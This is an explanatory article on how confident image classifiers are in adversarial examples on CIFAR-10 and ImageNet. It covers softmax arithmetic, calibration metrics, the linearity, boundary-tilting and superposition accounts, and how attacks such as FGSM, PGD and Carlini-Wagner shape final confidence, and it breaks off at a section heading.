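# Prediction confidence of adversarial examples on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

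## What is the confidence of an adversarial example, and how is it measured?

An image classifier is a program that takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a label from a fixed list, along with a probability for every label on that list. Most classifiers today are neural networks, whose internal numbers (the weights) come from training on labelled photographs. An adversarial example is a picture that someone has altered slightly so that the classifier gives it the wrong label, although a person would still name the original object. According to NIST (2025), the US standards institute, two research groups independently found an effective way to make such pictures for neural networks in 2013.

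The confidence of an adversarial example is the probability the network assigns to the wrong label. Published figures range from under 25% to 100%. In *Towards Calibration Enhanced Network by Inverse Adversarial Attack* (2025), for instance, a small change to a photograph of a Samoyed, a white sled dog, leads a widely used network called ResNet50 to label it "Eskimo", another sled-dog class, with 76% confidence. That 76% is hard to interpret on its own because it depends on how many classes the network divides its probability among. An average over many such pictures also depends on which pictures it includes.

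### The two datasets

Most of the measurements come from two collections of labelled images, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* describes the first as 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, 10,000 of them for testing. Each image belongs to exactly one of ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so an image consists of 3,072 numbers.

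ImageNet is far larger than CIFAR-10. Attack papers usually use the name for the subset that *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes, which has 1,000 classes and one true label per photograph. The 2012 edition holds 1,431,167 annotated images. The photographs vary in size, and networks usually shrink or crop them to about 224 by 224 pixels, depending on the network. At 224 by 224, each image consists of 150,528 numbers, 49 times as many as in CIFAR-10.

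### From logits to a percentage

The last layer of a classifier produces one raw score per class, the logit. The softmax function turns the $K$ logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

The network predicts the class with the largest $p_k$, and that value is the confidence. For example, an invented CIFAR-10 picture of a cat might have a logit of 5 for cat, 3 for dog, 1 for frog and 0 for each of the other seven classes. The exponentials of the ten logits add up to 178.2.

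| Class | Logit | Exponential | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 5 | 148.4 | 83.3% |
| Dog | 3 | 20.1 | 11.3% |
| Frog | 1 | 2.7 | 1.5% |
| Each of the other seven | 0 | 1.0 | 0.6% |

The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding the same number to all ten doesn't change them. The logit margin is the gap between the largest and second-largest logits. Here it is 2, so cat is $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as probable as dog. If an attacker finds a perturbation that lowers the cat logit to 4 and raises the dog logit to 6, the network classifies the image as a dog with 86% confidence, again with a margin of 2.

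Since the probabilities add up to one, the largest of them cannot be smaller than $1/K$, and it equals $1/K$ only when all the classes tie. A CIFAR-10 network can therefore predict a class at barely more than 10%, and an ImageNet network at barely more than 0.1%. The number of classes matters well above the floor too. Keep the cat's logits from the table and add 990 further classes with a logit of 0, and the confidence drops from 83% to 13%, although cat leads dog by exactly as much as before. (Trained ImageNet networks spread their logits widely enough to give clean photographs high confidence all the same.)

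On either dataset, a confidence above 50% means that the predicted class is more probable than all the others combined. Below 50%, the meaning of a given confidence depends more on the number of classes. In *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017) changed a single pixel in ImageNet photographs and reported a mean confidence of 22.91% for AlexNet, an early ImageNet network. On CIFAR-10 that would be a weak lead, under three times the average probability of the other nine classes. On ImageNet it is about 300 times the average of the other 999. Su and colleagues nevertheless call the resulting distribution almost uniform, in a passage that gives the confidence as 5.53% rather than the 22.91% in their abstract and results table. The description fits neither figure, since even 5.53% would be nearly 60 times the average of the other classes.

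The minimum confidence also rises when a few classes hold nearly all the probability. In *How the Softmax Output is Misleading*, Ozbulak, De Neve and Van Messem (2018) built ImageNet examples in which only two of the thousand classes had significant probability, so the confidence could not fall below 50%.

### What the attacker wants, knows and may change

A targeted attack aims at a particular wrong class, such as turning a cat into a truck, while an untargeted attack accepts any wrong class. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, treat untargeted attacks as a shortcut for running a targeted attack against every wrong class and keeping the result closest to the original image. On CIFAR-10, Su and colleagues ran nine targeted attacks per image, one for each wrong class, and counted an untargeted success if any of them worked. The choice of target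 matters for targeted attacks, and Carlini and Wagner report results for a random class, the easiest class and the hardest.

*SoK* (2023), a review of black-box attacks, notes that some definitions of a wrong answer compare the new label with the true one, and others compare it with the network's label for the clean image. These definitions can disagree when the network misclassifies the clean image. Carlini and Wagner point out that if a network is right 80% of the time and the attacker may pick the easiest target, the attacker needs no perturbation on the other 20% of images.

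Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker uses the network's weights and its gradients, which measure how small changes to each pixel affect the output. A black-box attacker can only submit images and see the output. NIST divides black-box attacks into score-based attacks, which receive the probabilities or logits, and decision-based attacks, which receive only the label. A decision-based attacker therefore cannot see the confidence and has no direct way to raise it. The one-pixel attack is score-based. An attacker can also build adversarial examples on a substitute network and hope that they also fool the target, a property called transferability.

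The perturbation budget, written $\epsilon$, limits how far the altered image may lie from the original. Writing $\delta$ for the list of changes to the colour values, each on a scale from 0 to 1, the literature mostly uses one of the following measures:

- $L_0$ is the number of pixels that change. Carlini and Wagner count a pixel as changed if any of its three colour values differs.
- $L_2$ is the Euclidean length of the change, $\sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$.
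- $L_\infty$ is the largest change to any single value, $\max_i |\delta_i|$.

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking of attack-resistant networks, set the budgets that many later papers use. On CIFAR-10 it allows changes of up to 8/255 in $L_\infty$ (each colour value may move by up to 8 of its 255 brightness steps) or 0.5 in $L_2$, and on ImageNet up to 4/255 in $L_\infty$. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) still tests CIFAR-10 networks at 8/255, as well as at 2/255 and 4/255.

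A perturbation budget under one distance measure can't be converted into a budget under another. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives a perturbation of Euclidean length 1.74. Changing one black pixel to white gives almost the same length, 1.73, but looks completely different and has an $L_\infty$ size of 1, the maximum possible. On ImageNet, the smaller budget of 4/255, spread over 150,528 values, allows a Euclidean length of up to about 6.1. Carlini and Wagner acknowledge that none of these measures perfectly matches what people notice.

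For a fixed budget, the success rate is the share of attacked images whose label changes as the attacker intended. Robust accuracy is the share of images that the network still classifies correctly under the strongest attack tried. Croce and colleagues stress that a measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound, since a better attack may make the network misclassify more images.

### Averaging over successes

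Papers seldom report confidence one image at a time. The common recipe, which Su and colleagues spell out, adds up the probability of the wrong class over all successful perturbations and divides by the number of successes:

$$\text{adversarial confidence} = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{i \in S} \hat{p}(x_i')$$

Here $S$ is the set of images on which the attack succeeded, and $\hat{p}(x_i')$ is the confidence on the altered image. The sum excludes failed attacks, which can be badly misleading.

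Mean confidence can favor the weaker attack if each attack's mean covers only the images it fools. Suppose two attacks each try the same three images. Attack A fools the network on all three, with confidences of 99%, 60% and 50%, a mean of about 70%. Attack B fools it only on the first, at 99%. B has the higher mean despite a success rate of 33% against A's 100%, because A's mean includes the two harder images. Averaging only over the images that both attacks fool removes this problem, and here both means would be 99%.

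In their one-pixel experiments, Su and colleagues compared random pixel changes with differential evolution, a search method that keeps a population of candidate changes and recombines the best of them. Both methods had the same number of tries on Kaggle's version of the CIFAR-10 test images.

| Network | Random: success rate | Random: confidence | Evolution: success rate | Evolution: confidence |
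|---|---|---|---|---|
| AllConv | 49.70% | 87.73% | 68.71% | 79.40% |
| Network in Network | 41.72% | 75.83% | 72.85% | 75.02% |
| VGG16 | 15.57% | 59.90% | 63.53% | 65.25% |

On AllConv, a network built entirely from convolution layers, random search succeeds less often than differential evolution, but its average confidence is eight percentage points higher. If differential evolution fooled the network on every image that random search did, and at the same confidence, then its additional successes averaged only about 58% confidence. Nobody has checked that assumption, and the two procedures recorded confidence somewhat differently (for random search, it was the highest wrong-class probability among 100 attempts), so the additional successes may not explain the whole gap. On VGG16, by contrast, differential evolution has both the higher success rate and the higher confidence.

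The measured confidence also depends on which images are included. On the original CIFAR-10 test images, Su and colleagues attacked only those that the network classified correctly. On the Kaggle version, they attacked all of them and treated the network's prediction as the true label. Studies of calibration often average confidence over every wrong prediction under attack, including those for images that the network misclassified before the attack.

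### Calibration and overconfidence

A confidence of 90% is too high if the network is right less than 90% of the time at that confidence. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, call a network perfectly calibrated if, for every value $p$, a share $p$ of the predictions made with confidence $p$ is correct. For example, 80 of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8 should be correct. They found that the deep networks of their day were on average more confident than accurate, but *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found that some newer families of ImageNet networks are both accurate and well calibrated.

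The usual summary figure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. One sorts $n$ predictions into bins $B_1, \dots, B_M$ by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and mean confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n} \left| \text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m) \right|$$

Suppose a network makes 100 predictions. Sixty have a mean confidence of 0.95, and 90% of those are right. The other 40 have a mean confidence of 0.65, and half of those are right. The network's expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.09.

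Overconfidence has a narrower technical meaning. Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Models are less Over-Confident*, a comparison of attack-resistant networks with ordinary ones, define it as the mean confidence on wrong predictions, with underconfidence as its counterpart on correct ones:

$$o = \mathbb{E}[\hat{p} \mid \hat{y} \neq y], \qquad u = \mathbb{E}[1 - \hat{p} \mid \hat{y} = y]$$

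where $\hat{y}$ is the predicted label and $y$ the true one. Multiplying $o$ by the share of wrong predictions and subtracting $u$ times the share of correct ones gives mean confidence minus accuracy, and the size of that difference can never exceed the ECE.

Overconfidence here means the average confidence of a network's wrong predictions, so even a perfectly calibrated network can have a high value. If such a network makes every prediction at 0.8 confidence, 20% of its predictions are wrong and its overconfidence is 0.8. Grabinski and colleagues say that overconfidence should ideally be zero, but with softmax it cannot fall below 0.1 on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, unless the network makes no mistakes.

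Under a strong attack an ordinary network may get almost every image wrong. Accuracy is then zero in every bin, and the formula reduces to

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n} \, \text{conf}(B_m) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \hat{p}_i$$

which is simply the mean confidence on wrong predictions under another name. Grabinski and colleagues ran into this with ordinary networks on CIFAR-100, a 100-class sibling of CIFAR-10, and judged the figure meaningless there.

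A network that is usually wrong can also have a low ECE. If an attack leaves a CIFAR-10 classifier with 10 correct answers out of 100, all 100 at 12% confidence, the ECE is 0.02, far lower than the 0.09 of the network above that was right 74% of the time. Grabinski and colleagues consider ECE hard to interpret whenever accuracy is below 50%. That is a sensible rule of thumb, though the formula doesn't change at 50%. Any accuracy threshold leaves another problem, because calibration compares confidence with accuracy over some population of images, and an attacker picks images precisely because the network gets them wrong.

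Researchers still report ECE under attack, and it is better to report accuracy with it. *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (2025) plots ECE against robust accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) also reports the mean confidence on incorrect predictions separately, which is 63.77% for a baseline ResNet-18 under a 100-step white-box attack.

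## Why can a small perturbation produce a confident wrong answer?

To relabel the invented cat as a dog with 86% confidence, an attacker had to lower one logit by 1 and raise another by 3. The usual CIFAR-10 budget lets each colour value move by at most 8/255, about 3% of its range, yet such faint changes can move a logit by whole units. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that deep networks are too linear, and that in a linear model thousands of tiny changes add up to a large one. This became the most widely accepted explanation, whereas earlier speculation had blamed the networks' extreme non-linearity.

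### How small changes add up

Take a linear classifier with only two classes, cat and dog. It multiplies each colour value $x_i$ by a weight $w_i$ and adds up the products and a constant:

$$m(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{d} w_i x_i + b$$

Here $m$ is the cat logit minus the dog logit, so the model predicts cat when $m$ is positive and dog when it is negative. With two classes, the softmax gives cat a probability of $1/(1+e^{-m})$.

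A perturbation $\delta$ changes $m$ by $\sum_i w_i \delta_i$. If no $\delta_i$ may exceed $\epsilon$ in size, the attacker does best to move every colour value by the full $\epsilon$ against the sign of its weight, $\delta_i = -\epsilon \, \text{sign}(w_i)$. Each term of the sum is then as low as it can go, and

$$m(x+\delta) - m(x) = -\epsilon \sum_{i=1}^{d} |w_i|$$

If the weights have an average size $a$, the shift is $\epsilon a d$. It grows in proportion to the number of colour values $d$, while the largest change to any one of them stays at $\epsilon$. The formula ignores the ends of the brightness scale, where a value already at 0 can't go lower.

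That proportional growth assumes that the average weight stays the same as images get larger. If the Euclidean length of the weight vector, $\lVert w \rVert$, stays the same instead, then more colour values mean smaller weights. Gaussian weights have an average size of $\lVert w \rVert \sqrt{2/(\pi d)}$, and the shift becomes

$$\epsilon \, d \, \lVert w \rVert \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi d}} = \epsilon \, \lVert w \rVert \sqrt{\frac{2d}{\pi}}$$

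which grows only with the square root of $d$.

For a CIFAR-10 image, $d$ is 3,072. Suppose the weights are Gaussian, the weight vector has length 3, and $\epsilon$ is 8/255. The average absolute weight is then 0.043, so each colour value contributes about 0.0014 to the shift on average, and all 3,072 together contribute about 4.2. If a photograph has $m = 2$, the classifier labels it as a cat with 88% confidence. The shift moves $m$ to about $-2.2$, and the classifier then labels the photograph as a dog with 90% confidence.

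The direction of the changes matters as much as their number. If a coin flip decides whether each colour value goes up or down by 8/255, most of the effects cancel, and the typical shift is $\epsilon \lVert w \rVert$, or 0.09. The classifier would still label the photograph as a cat, with about 87% to 89% confidence. This is why a classifier can label a photograph correctly despite random noise but misclassify it after a deliberate perturbation of the same size.

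### From a linear classifier to a deep network

A deep network consists largely of linear parts, although the network as a whole is nonlinear. The most common building block, the ReLU, passes a positive input on unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that designers choose such units because their linear behavior makes training easier, and argue that this behavior also makes networks easy to perturb.

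Close to a given image, the slopes of the logits take the place of the weights, and the shift is roughly $\epsilon \sum_i |\partial m / \partial x_i|$. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial Examples* (2017) gives the matching formula for all the logits at once, for a single step of Euclidean length $\epsilon$ up the gradient of the loss (the error that training minimises):

$$h(x') \approx h(x) + \epsilon \, \frac{J^{\top} J g}{\lVert J g \rVert_2}$$

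The vector $h$ contains the logits, $J$ contains the slope of every logit with respect to every colour value, and $g$ contains the slope of the loss with respect to every logit. $Jg$ is therefore the gradient of the loss in pixel space. Dividing it by its length fixes the step size, and multiplying by $J^{\top}$ converts the step back into changes in the logits. The formula omits terms of order $\epsilon^2$, so it becomes unreliable if the slopes change much over the step.

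Goodfellow and colleagues turned the idea into an attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It computes the gradient of the loss $L$ once and takes one step:

$$\delta = \epsilon \, \text{sign}(\nabla_x L)$$

On the two-class linear classifier, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) gives exactly the best perturbation derived above. FGSM takes a single straight step, which should often fail on a strongly curved function, so "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" treats its success on deep networks as evidence that the networks behave almost linearly.

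*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* shows an ImageNet photograph that GoogLeNet, a network from 2014, labels "panda" with 57.7% confidence. After one FGSM step with $\epsilon = 0.007$ on GoogLeNet's scale for pixel values, the network labels it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. (GoogLeNet labels the added pattern by itself "nematode", with 8.2% confidence.) Because probabilities sum to 100%, gibbon had at most 42.3% before the attack, and panda had at most 0.7% after it. The difference between the two logits therefore changed by at least 5.3, a little more than in the worked example.

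Goodfellow and colleagues also attacked whole test sets, which give better evidence about the average than a single picture. On CIFAR-10, they attacked a convolutional maxout network, in which each unit outputs the largest of several linear functions. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, FGSM produced an error rate of 87.15%, and the network's mean confidence in its wrong labels was 96.6%. That $\epsilon$ applies to preprocessed images whose values have a standard deviation of about 0.5, so it isn't comparable with a perturbation limit of 8/255 on ordinary pixel values.

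"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" also reports results for FGSM with $\epsilon = 0.25$ on MNIST, a set of small grey images of handwritten digits. A maxout network misclassified 89.4% of the attacked digits, with a mean confidence of 97.6%. A shallow softmax classifier, whose logits are exactly linear in the pixels, misclassified 99.9%, with a mean confidence of only 79.3%. Linearity may explain why FGSM works so well on the shallow classifier, but the less linear maxout network was more confident in its wrong answers.

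Goodfellow and colleagues also tracked the ten logits of a maxout network as they moved one image of a 4 along the FGSM direction. The logits changed nearly linearly, and the wrong label held over a wide range of $\epsilon$. This near-linearity helps explain the very high confidence. Once the image has crossed the boundary between two classes, each one-unit increase in the gap between their logits multiplies the odds in favour of the wrong class over the right one by $e$, about 2.7. A gap of only a few units can therefore leave the right class with a probability under 1%.

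### A boundary close to the data

In the worked example, a shift of 4.2 changes the label only because it exceeds the clean image's margin of 2. Tanay and Griffin (2016) object in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* that the argument from dimension leaves out this comparison between shift and margin. If an image gets more pixels while weights and pixel values keep their typical sizes, the sum $\sum_i w_i x_i$ grows in proportion to the shift.

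To test whether extra dimensions help an attacker, researchers enlarged MNIST images of 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 pixels to 200 by 200, which gives 51 times as many pixels. On each version they trained a linear support vector machine, a classifier that fits the boundary with the widest gap between two classes. Making it misclassify 99% of the test digits took a perturbation of Euclidean length 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. Both are a root-mean-square change of about 0.16 per pixel, so the extra dimensions gave the attacker no advantage.

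Tanay and Griffin also constructed a linear problem without adversarial examples. In its 100-by-100-pixel images, the left half is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. The support vector machine learned to ignore the left half and weight all 5,000 pixels on the right about equally. To reach the boundary from a black half, an attacker has to turn it mid-grey, and by then a person would also place the image between the classes. A perturbation of at most 8/255 per pixel covers only 6% of that distance. Adding up the small changes over 5,000 pixels isn't enough to cross the boundary, because the margin is also summed over those pixels.

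Tanay and Griffin argue that adversarial examples arise when the boundary between classes runs close to the data. Natural images vary a great deal in some directions of pixel space and hardly at all in others. A classifier can put large weights on a direction in which the training images barely differ, with little effect on its answers for those images. But these weights tilt the boundary until it lies almost alongside the data, so a small step in that direction crosses it. Tanay and Griffin calculate an example with Gaussian data whose variance in one direction is a millionth of the variance in the other. Tilting the boundary from 9° to 81° changes the label of only 0.2% of the points.

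They found such tilting when they varied regularisation, the penalty that keeps a classifier from fitting its training data too closely. They compared each support vector machine trained to tell 3s from 7s with a simple classifier that picks the class with the nearer average image. The angle between the two classifiers' weight vectors was about 5% of a right angle under strong regularisation and 92% under weak regularisation. The weakly regularised machines also made more errors on new digits than machines with intermediate regularisation, so the tilt came from overfitting. All of this concerns linear classifiers, and the extension to deep networks is an analogy.

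Reflecting an image through a linear boundary flips the sign of $m$, so the wrong class receives the same confidence that the right class had. In the worked example, the boundary is at a distance of $m/\lVert w \rVert = 2/3$ from the photograph. The mirror image is at 4/3, and the classifier would label it "dog" with 88% confidence. Tilting the boundary brings both the boundary and the mirror image closer to the photograph. But a photograph classified with high confidence has a large $m$, so it can be close to the boundary only if the weights are large.

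### Training that rewards larger logits

Ordinary training favours large weights. In the two-class case, the loss on a correctly labelled example with margin $m$ is $\log(1+e^{-m})$. This loss falls from 0.127 at a margin of 2 to 0.018 at 4 and 0.0025 at 6, but never reaches zero. Once a linear classifier gets all its training examples right, multiplying the weights and the constant term by any number above 1 lowers the loss further.

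Such a multiplication doesn't change a single label, on clean images or on attacked ones, because it enlarges the margin and the shift by the same factor. It does change the confidence, as the worked example illustrates:

| Weights multiplied by | Clean margin | Confidence in cat | Margin after the attack | Confidence in dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 88.1% | −2.2 | 89.7% |
| 2 | 4 | 98.2% | −4.3 | 98.7% |
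| 3 | 6 | 99.8% | −6.5 | 99.8% |

Whether the attack succeeds depends on the ratio of shift to margin, but the network's confidence in the wrong answer also depends on the overall scale of the logits. Two networks can therefore make the same mistakes under attack, one with 90% confidence and the other with 99.8%. In practice, the logits don't grow forever, because training ends after a limited number of steps and most recipes include weight decay, a penalty on large weights.

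In *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2020) measured the effect of weight decay on MNIST networks with two hidden layers of 200 units. They attacked each network with FGSM at increasing budgets. The accuracy curves for different amounts of weight decay crossed repeatedly, while the confidence curves stayed clearly separate. They conclude that linearity contributes to high confidence. But weight decay makes a network less steep rather than less linear, and the scale of the logits explains their result at least as well. The confidence curves also seem to average over all attacked images, including ones the network still classified correctly. Li and colleagues attribute a small bounce in these curves near $\epsilon = 0.14$ to most images switching from losing probability for the correct class to gaining it for a wrong one.

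### Probabilities that must add up to one

Goodfellow and colleagues tried one kind of model that doesn't respond linearly at all. A radial-basis network gives a high output only near a stored centre $\mu$, and its output falls towards zero with distance in every direction:

$$p(y=1 \mid x) = \exp\left((x-\mu)^{\top} \beta \, (x-\mu)\right)$$

where $\beta$ makes the exponent negative away from the centre. With $\epsilon = 0.25$ on MNIST, FGSM still produced an error rate of 55.4%. The mean confidence on the mistakes, however, was 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on clean test images. The attack succeeds on more than half the digits, but the wrong answers come with almost no confidence, which is what one would expect if linear responses cause the high figures elsewhere.

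A softmax over ten classes always gives its top class at least 10%, so a mean confidence of 1.2% is possible only because this network's probabilities don't have to add up to one. The network therefore differs from a maxout network in both its radial-basis units and its outputs, and the comparison can't show how much each difference contributes to the low confidence. Radial-basis units also generalise poorly, and when Goodfellow and colleagues trained deeper versions, every model that resisted the attack had a high error on its training data.

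The requirement that softmax probabilities sum to one could by itself raise confidence, because the softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Suppose an image matches no class well, so that nine of ten logits are $-5$ and the tenth is $-1$. The softmax gives the tenth class a probability of 86%. A sigmoid, which converts each logit to a probability separately, $1/(1+e^{-z})$, gives it only 27%.

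Li and colleagues tested the softmax constraint by training two copies of their MNIST network, one with a softmax and one with a separate sigmoid for each class, and attacking both with FGSM. The sigmoid network had lower confidence, which they regard as confirming the hypothesis. The softmax network lost accuracy faster up to about $\epsilon = 0.1$, but at larger budgets the sigmoid network's accuracy fell lower, almost to zero. They attribute this reversal to the softmax, under which any probability the correct class loses must go to other classes, causing the first mistakes sooner. At larger budgets the same constraint limits the attack, because a wrong class can only rise further at the expense of the others, whereas a sigmoid output can rise freely. Beyond $\epsilon = 0.2$ the sigmoid network's confidence fell again.

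This is evidence that the constraint plays a real but limited role. The two copies also differ in their training loss, because sigmoids need a different one. Part of the drop may reflect a change in what "confidence" measures, since a sigmoid can turn the same logits into a smaller number, as in the example with 86% and 27%.

Goodfellow and colleagues similarly replaced the softmax with sigmoids in a maxout network for MNIST and tested both versions on Gaussian noise. They counted an error whenever the network gave any class a probability above 50%. With the softmax, 98.35% of the noise images were errors, with a mean confidence of 92.8%. With sigmoids, 68% were errors, with a mean confidence of 87.9%. At least on noise, removing the softmax's constraint that probabilities sum to 1 reduced the number of errors much more than it reduced their confidence.

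### High confidence far from the data

The noise results raise the possibility that networks are overconfident wherever they have seen no training data, and that adversarial examples are one instance of this. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved a theorem about networks whose layers are linear apart from ReLU-type units and pooling (taking the maximum or average of neighbouring values). Such a network divides the input space into a finite number of flat-sided regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. If no two classes have identical slopes in any region, then for almost every input $x$, the confidence on the scaled input $\alpha x$ approaches 100% as $\alpha$ grows without limit.

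As $\alpha$ grows, $\alpha x$ moves outward along a straight line. The regions are convex and finite in number, so the line eventually enters one that it never leaves. From then on, every logit changes at a constant rate, and since no two classes have the same slopes, one logit almost always grows faster than all the others. Its lead then increases without bound, so its softmax probability approaches 1.

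The theorem describes what happens far enough from the data, but an adversarial example stays close to a real photograph, so the theorem alone doesn't cover small perturbations. It sets no minimum for how fast the logits separate near that photograph, so it can hold for a network that no small perturbation could fool. It doesn't concern wrong answers either, because a vastly brightened noise image has no right label. Hein and colleagues note that it doesn't directly apply to images, whose pixel values must stay between 0 and 1.

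Their experiments used inputs closer to the range of real images. They multiplied random noise images by ever larger factors until a CIFAR-10 network gave 99.9% confidence, which took a median factor of 8.1. After they cut the enlarged values back to the valid range, 99.9% of the images still received more than 95% confidence. Even a network they had trained to give low confidence on noise reached 99.9% confidence at a median factor of 45.3, as the theorem requires.

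The same paper also reports an attack on the CIFAR-10 test images with projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small gradient steps within the budget. With 80 steps and $\epsilon = 0.1$, roughly three times the usual 8/255, the ordinary network's mean confidence over the whole test set rose from 94.9% to 100.0%. Both the theorem and the linear account involve logits that change linearly as the input moves in one direction. The theorem reaches certainty by moving the input a long way, whereas a small perturbation of a photograph can produce high confidence only if the logits change steeply.

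### Is it necessary to change many pixels?

Su, Vargas and Sakurai questioned the linear account because they had fooled networks by changing a single pixel, which suggests that many small changes may not need to accumulate to cause the error. A defender of the account can reply that the single change is very large. Turning a black pixel white changes each of its three colour values by 32 times the 8/255 budget, and the change has about the same Euclidean length as a full-budget change to the whole image.

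The reply only partly succeeds. In the two-class example, three weights of average size add up to 0.13. Even the most sensitive of the 1,024 pixels would typically shift the margin by only about 0.35, assuming that all three of its colours could cross their whole range. That is far too little to overturn a clean margin of 2. So if changing one pixel fools a network, either the clean image had a very thin margin, or the network responds to that pixel far more strongly than a linear model with evenly scattered weights would. The linear account can allow for a few very large weights, but then those weights would explain the error, rather than the number of dimensions.

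### Superposition

Recent work traces adversarial examples to how a network stores information. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) and *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) both start from the observation that a layer can represent more features than it has dimensions, where a feature is a property of the input to which the network assigns a direction in the layer. This is called superposition. The directions can't all be at right angles, so activating one feature slightly activates others, which is called interference. On ordinary images, few features are active and the interference stays small. An attacker can activate many features slightly so that their interference adds up.

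Stevinson and colleagues worked out what this means for the logits. Write $w_c$ for the weights with which the last layer reads off class $c$. An attack that moves the layer's input along $w_k - w_j$, to turn class $j$ into class $k$, changes the logit of every class $\ell$ by an amount

$$\Delta z_\ell \propto w_\ell^{\top}(w_k - w_j)$$

The researchers inserted a narrow layer before the last layer of vision transformers, a newer type of image network, and attacked the networks using PGD with a perturbation budget of 2/255. For CIFAR-10, they compared the formula's pattern with the pattern that successful perturbations produced, leaving out classes $j$ and $k$. The correlation was 0.89 when the narrow layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten, one per class. In one example, the perturbation that changed the prediction from truck to car also raised the logit for ship and lowered the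 logit for horse.

Stevinson and colleagues present this as a refinement of the linear account, in which linearity lets gradient attacks work and superposition determines which directions are sensitive. They claim that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples, though not necessary. In one of their synthetic experiments, a purely linear network with as many dimensions as classes had no adversarial examples in 1,000 attempts, because every perturbation that changed its answer also changed the correct answer. This suggests that linearity alone is not sufficient, as do Tanay and Griffin's results with black and white half-images.

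Superposition explains misclassification better than it explains confidence. Gorton and Lewis list six phenomena it might explain, including the noise-like look of perturbations and their transfer between networks, but high confidence isn't one of them. Their experiments measure how well a model reconstructs its input, how well a second network can decompose its internal activity, and how many features are active. PGD raised the number of active features in the last stage of an ImageNet ResNet18 from 126 to 351, while FGSM barely changed it, at 128, but these counts can't be converted into a softmax probability.

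The formula of Stevinson and colleagues comes closer to explaining confidence because it describes changes in logits. But it gives only the relative sizes of those changes. Confidence also depends on their absolute sizes, and calculating these requires the perturbation budget and the steepness of the network. Interference might even reduce confidence. If an attack towards "car" also raises the logit for "ship", "car" gets a smaller share of the probability than if the "ship" logit had not changed.

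## How do an attack's objective and stopping rule set the confidence?

In the two-class example, the photograph starts with a margin of 2 in favour of cat, and FGSM lowers that margin by 4.2 when it uses the full budget of 8/255. The two classes tie at 50% at about 3.8/255, which is less than half of the budget. The rest of the perturbation only raises the model's confidence in the wrong label.

| Change to each colour value | Margin | Label | Confidence |
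|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | Cat | 88% |
| 3/255 | 0.4 | Cat | 61% |
| 3.8/255 | 0 | Tie | 50% |
| 5/255 | −0.6 | Dog | 65% |
| 6/255 | −1.1 | Dog | 75% |
| 8/255 | −2.2 | Dog | 90% |

If the margin starts at $m$, falls at a constant rate and reaches zero at a budget of $\epsilon^*$, then the confidence in the wrong class at any larger budget $\epsilon$ is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-m(\epsilon/\epsilon^* - 1)}}$$

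With a clean margin of 2, a perturbation of four times $\epsilon^*$ gives the wrong class 99.8% confidence. The usual ImageNet budget allows a perturbation this large for some photographs. Carlini and Wagner made Inception v3, a widely used ImageNet network, misclassify photographs by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel. This changes each colour value by at most 1/255, a quarter of the usual budget.

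The decision boundary also gets closer to the images as training goes on. Mickisch, Assion and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, estimated the distance from images to the nearest boundary after each pass through the training data. On MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), the average distance shrank from the second pass onwards, even after error rates were low. An attack with a fixed perturbation size of 8/255 should then end further past the boundary, and with higher confidence, on a network that has trained for longer.

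Attacks differ mainly in what they do after the label changes. The last column below gives the final confidence each attack would produce in the two-class example.

| Attack | What it optimises | When it stops | Confidence in dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | Classification loss | After one full-size step | 90% at 8/255 |
| PGD | Classification loss | After a fixed number of steps | 90% at 8/255 |
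| DeepFool | Distance to the boundary | When the label changes | 51% |
| Carlini-Wagner | Distance, plus a penalty until the target leads by $\kappa$ | When the search ends | 50% at $\kappa=0$, 99% at $\kappa=5$ |
| Square Attack | Lead of the right class | Commonly when the label changes | Slightly above 50% |

### Attacks that spend the whole budget

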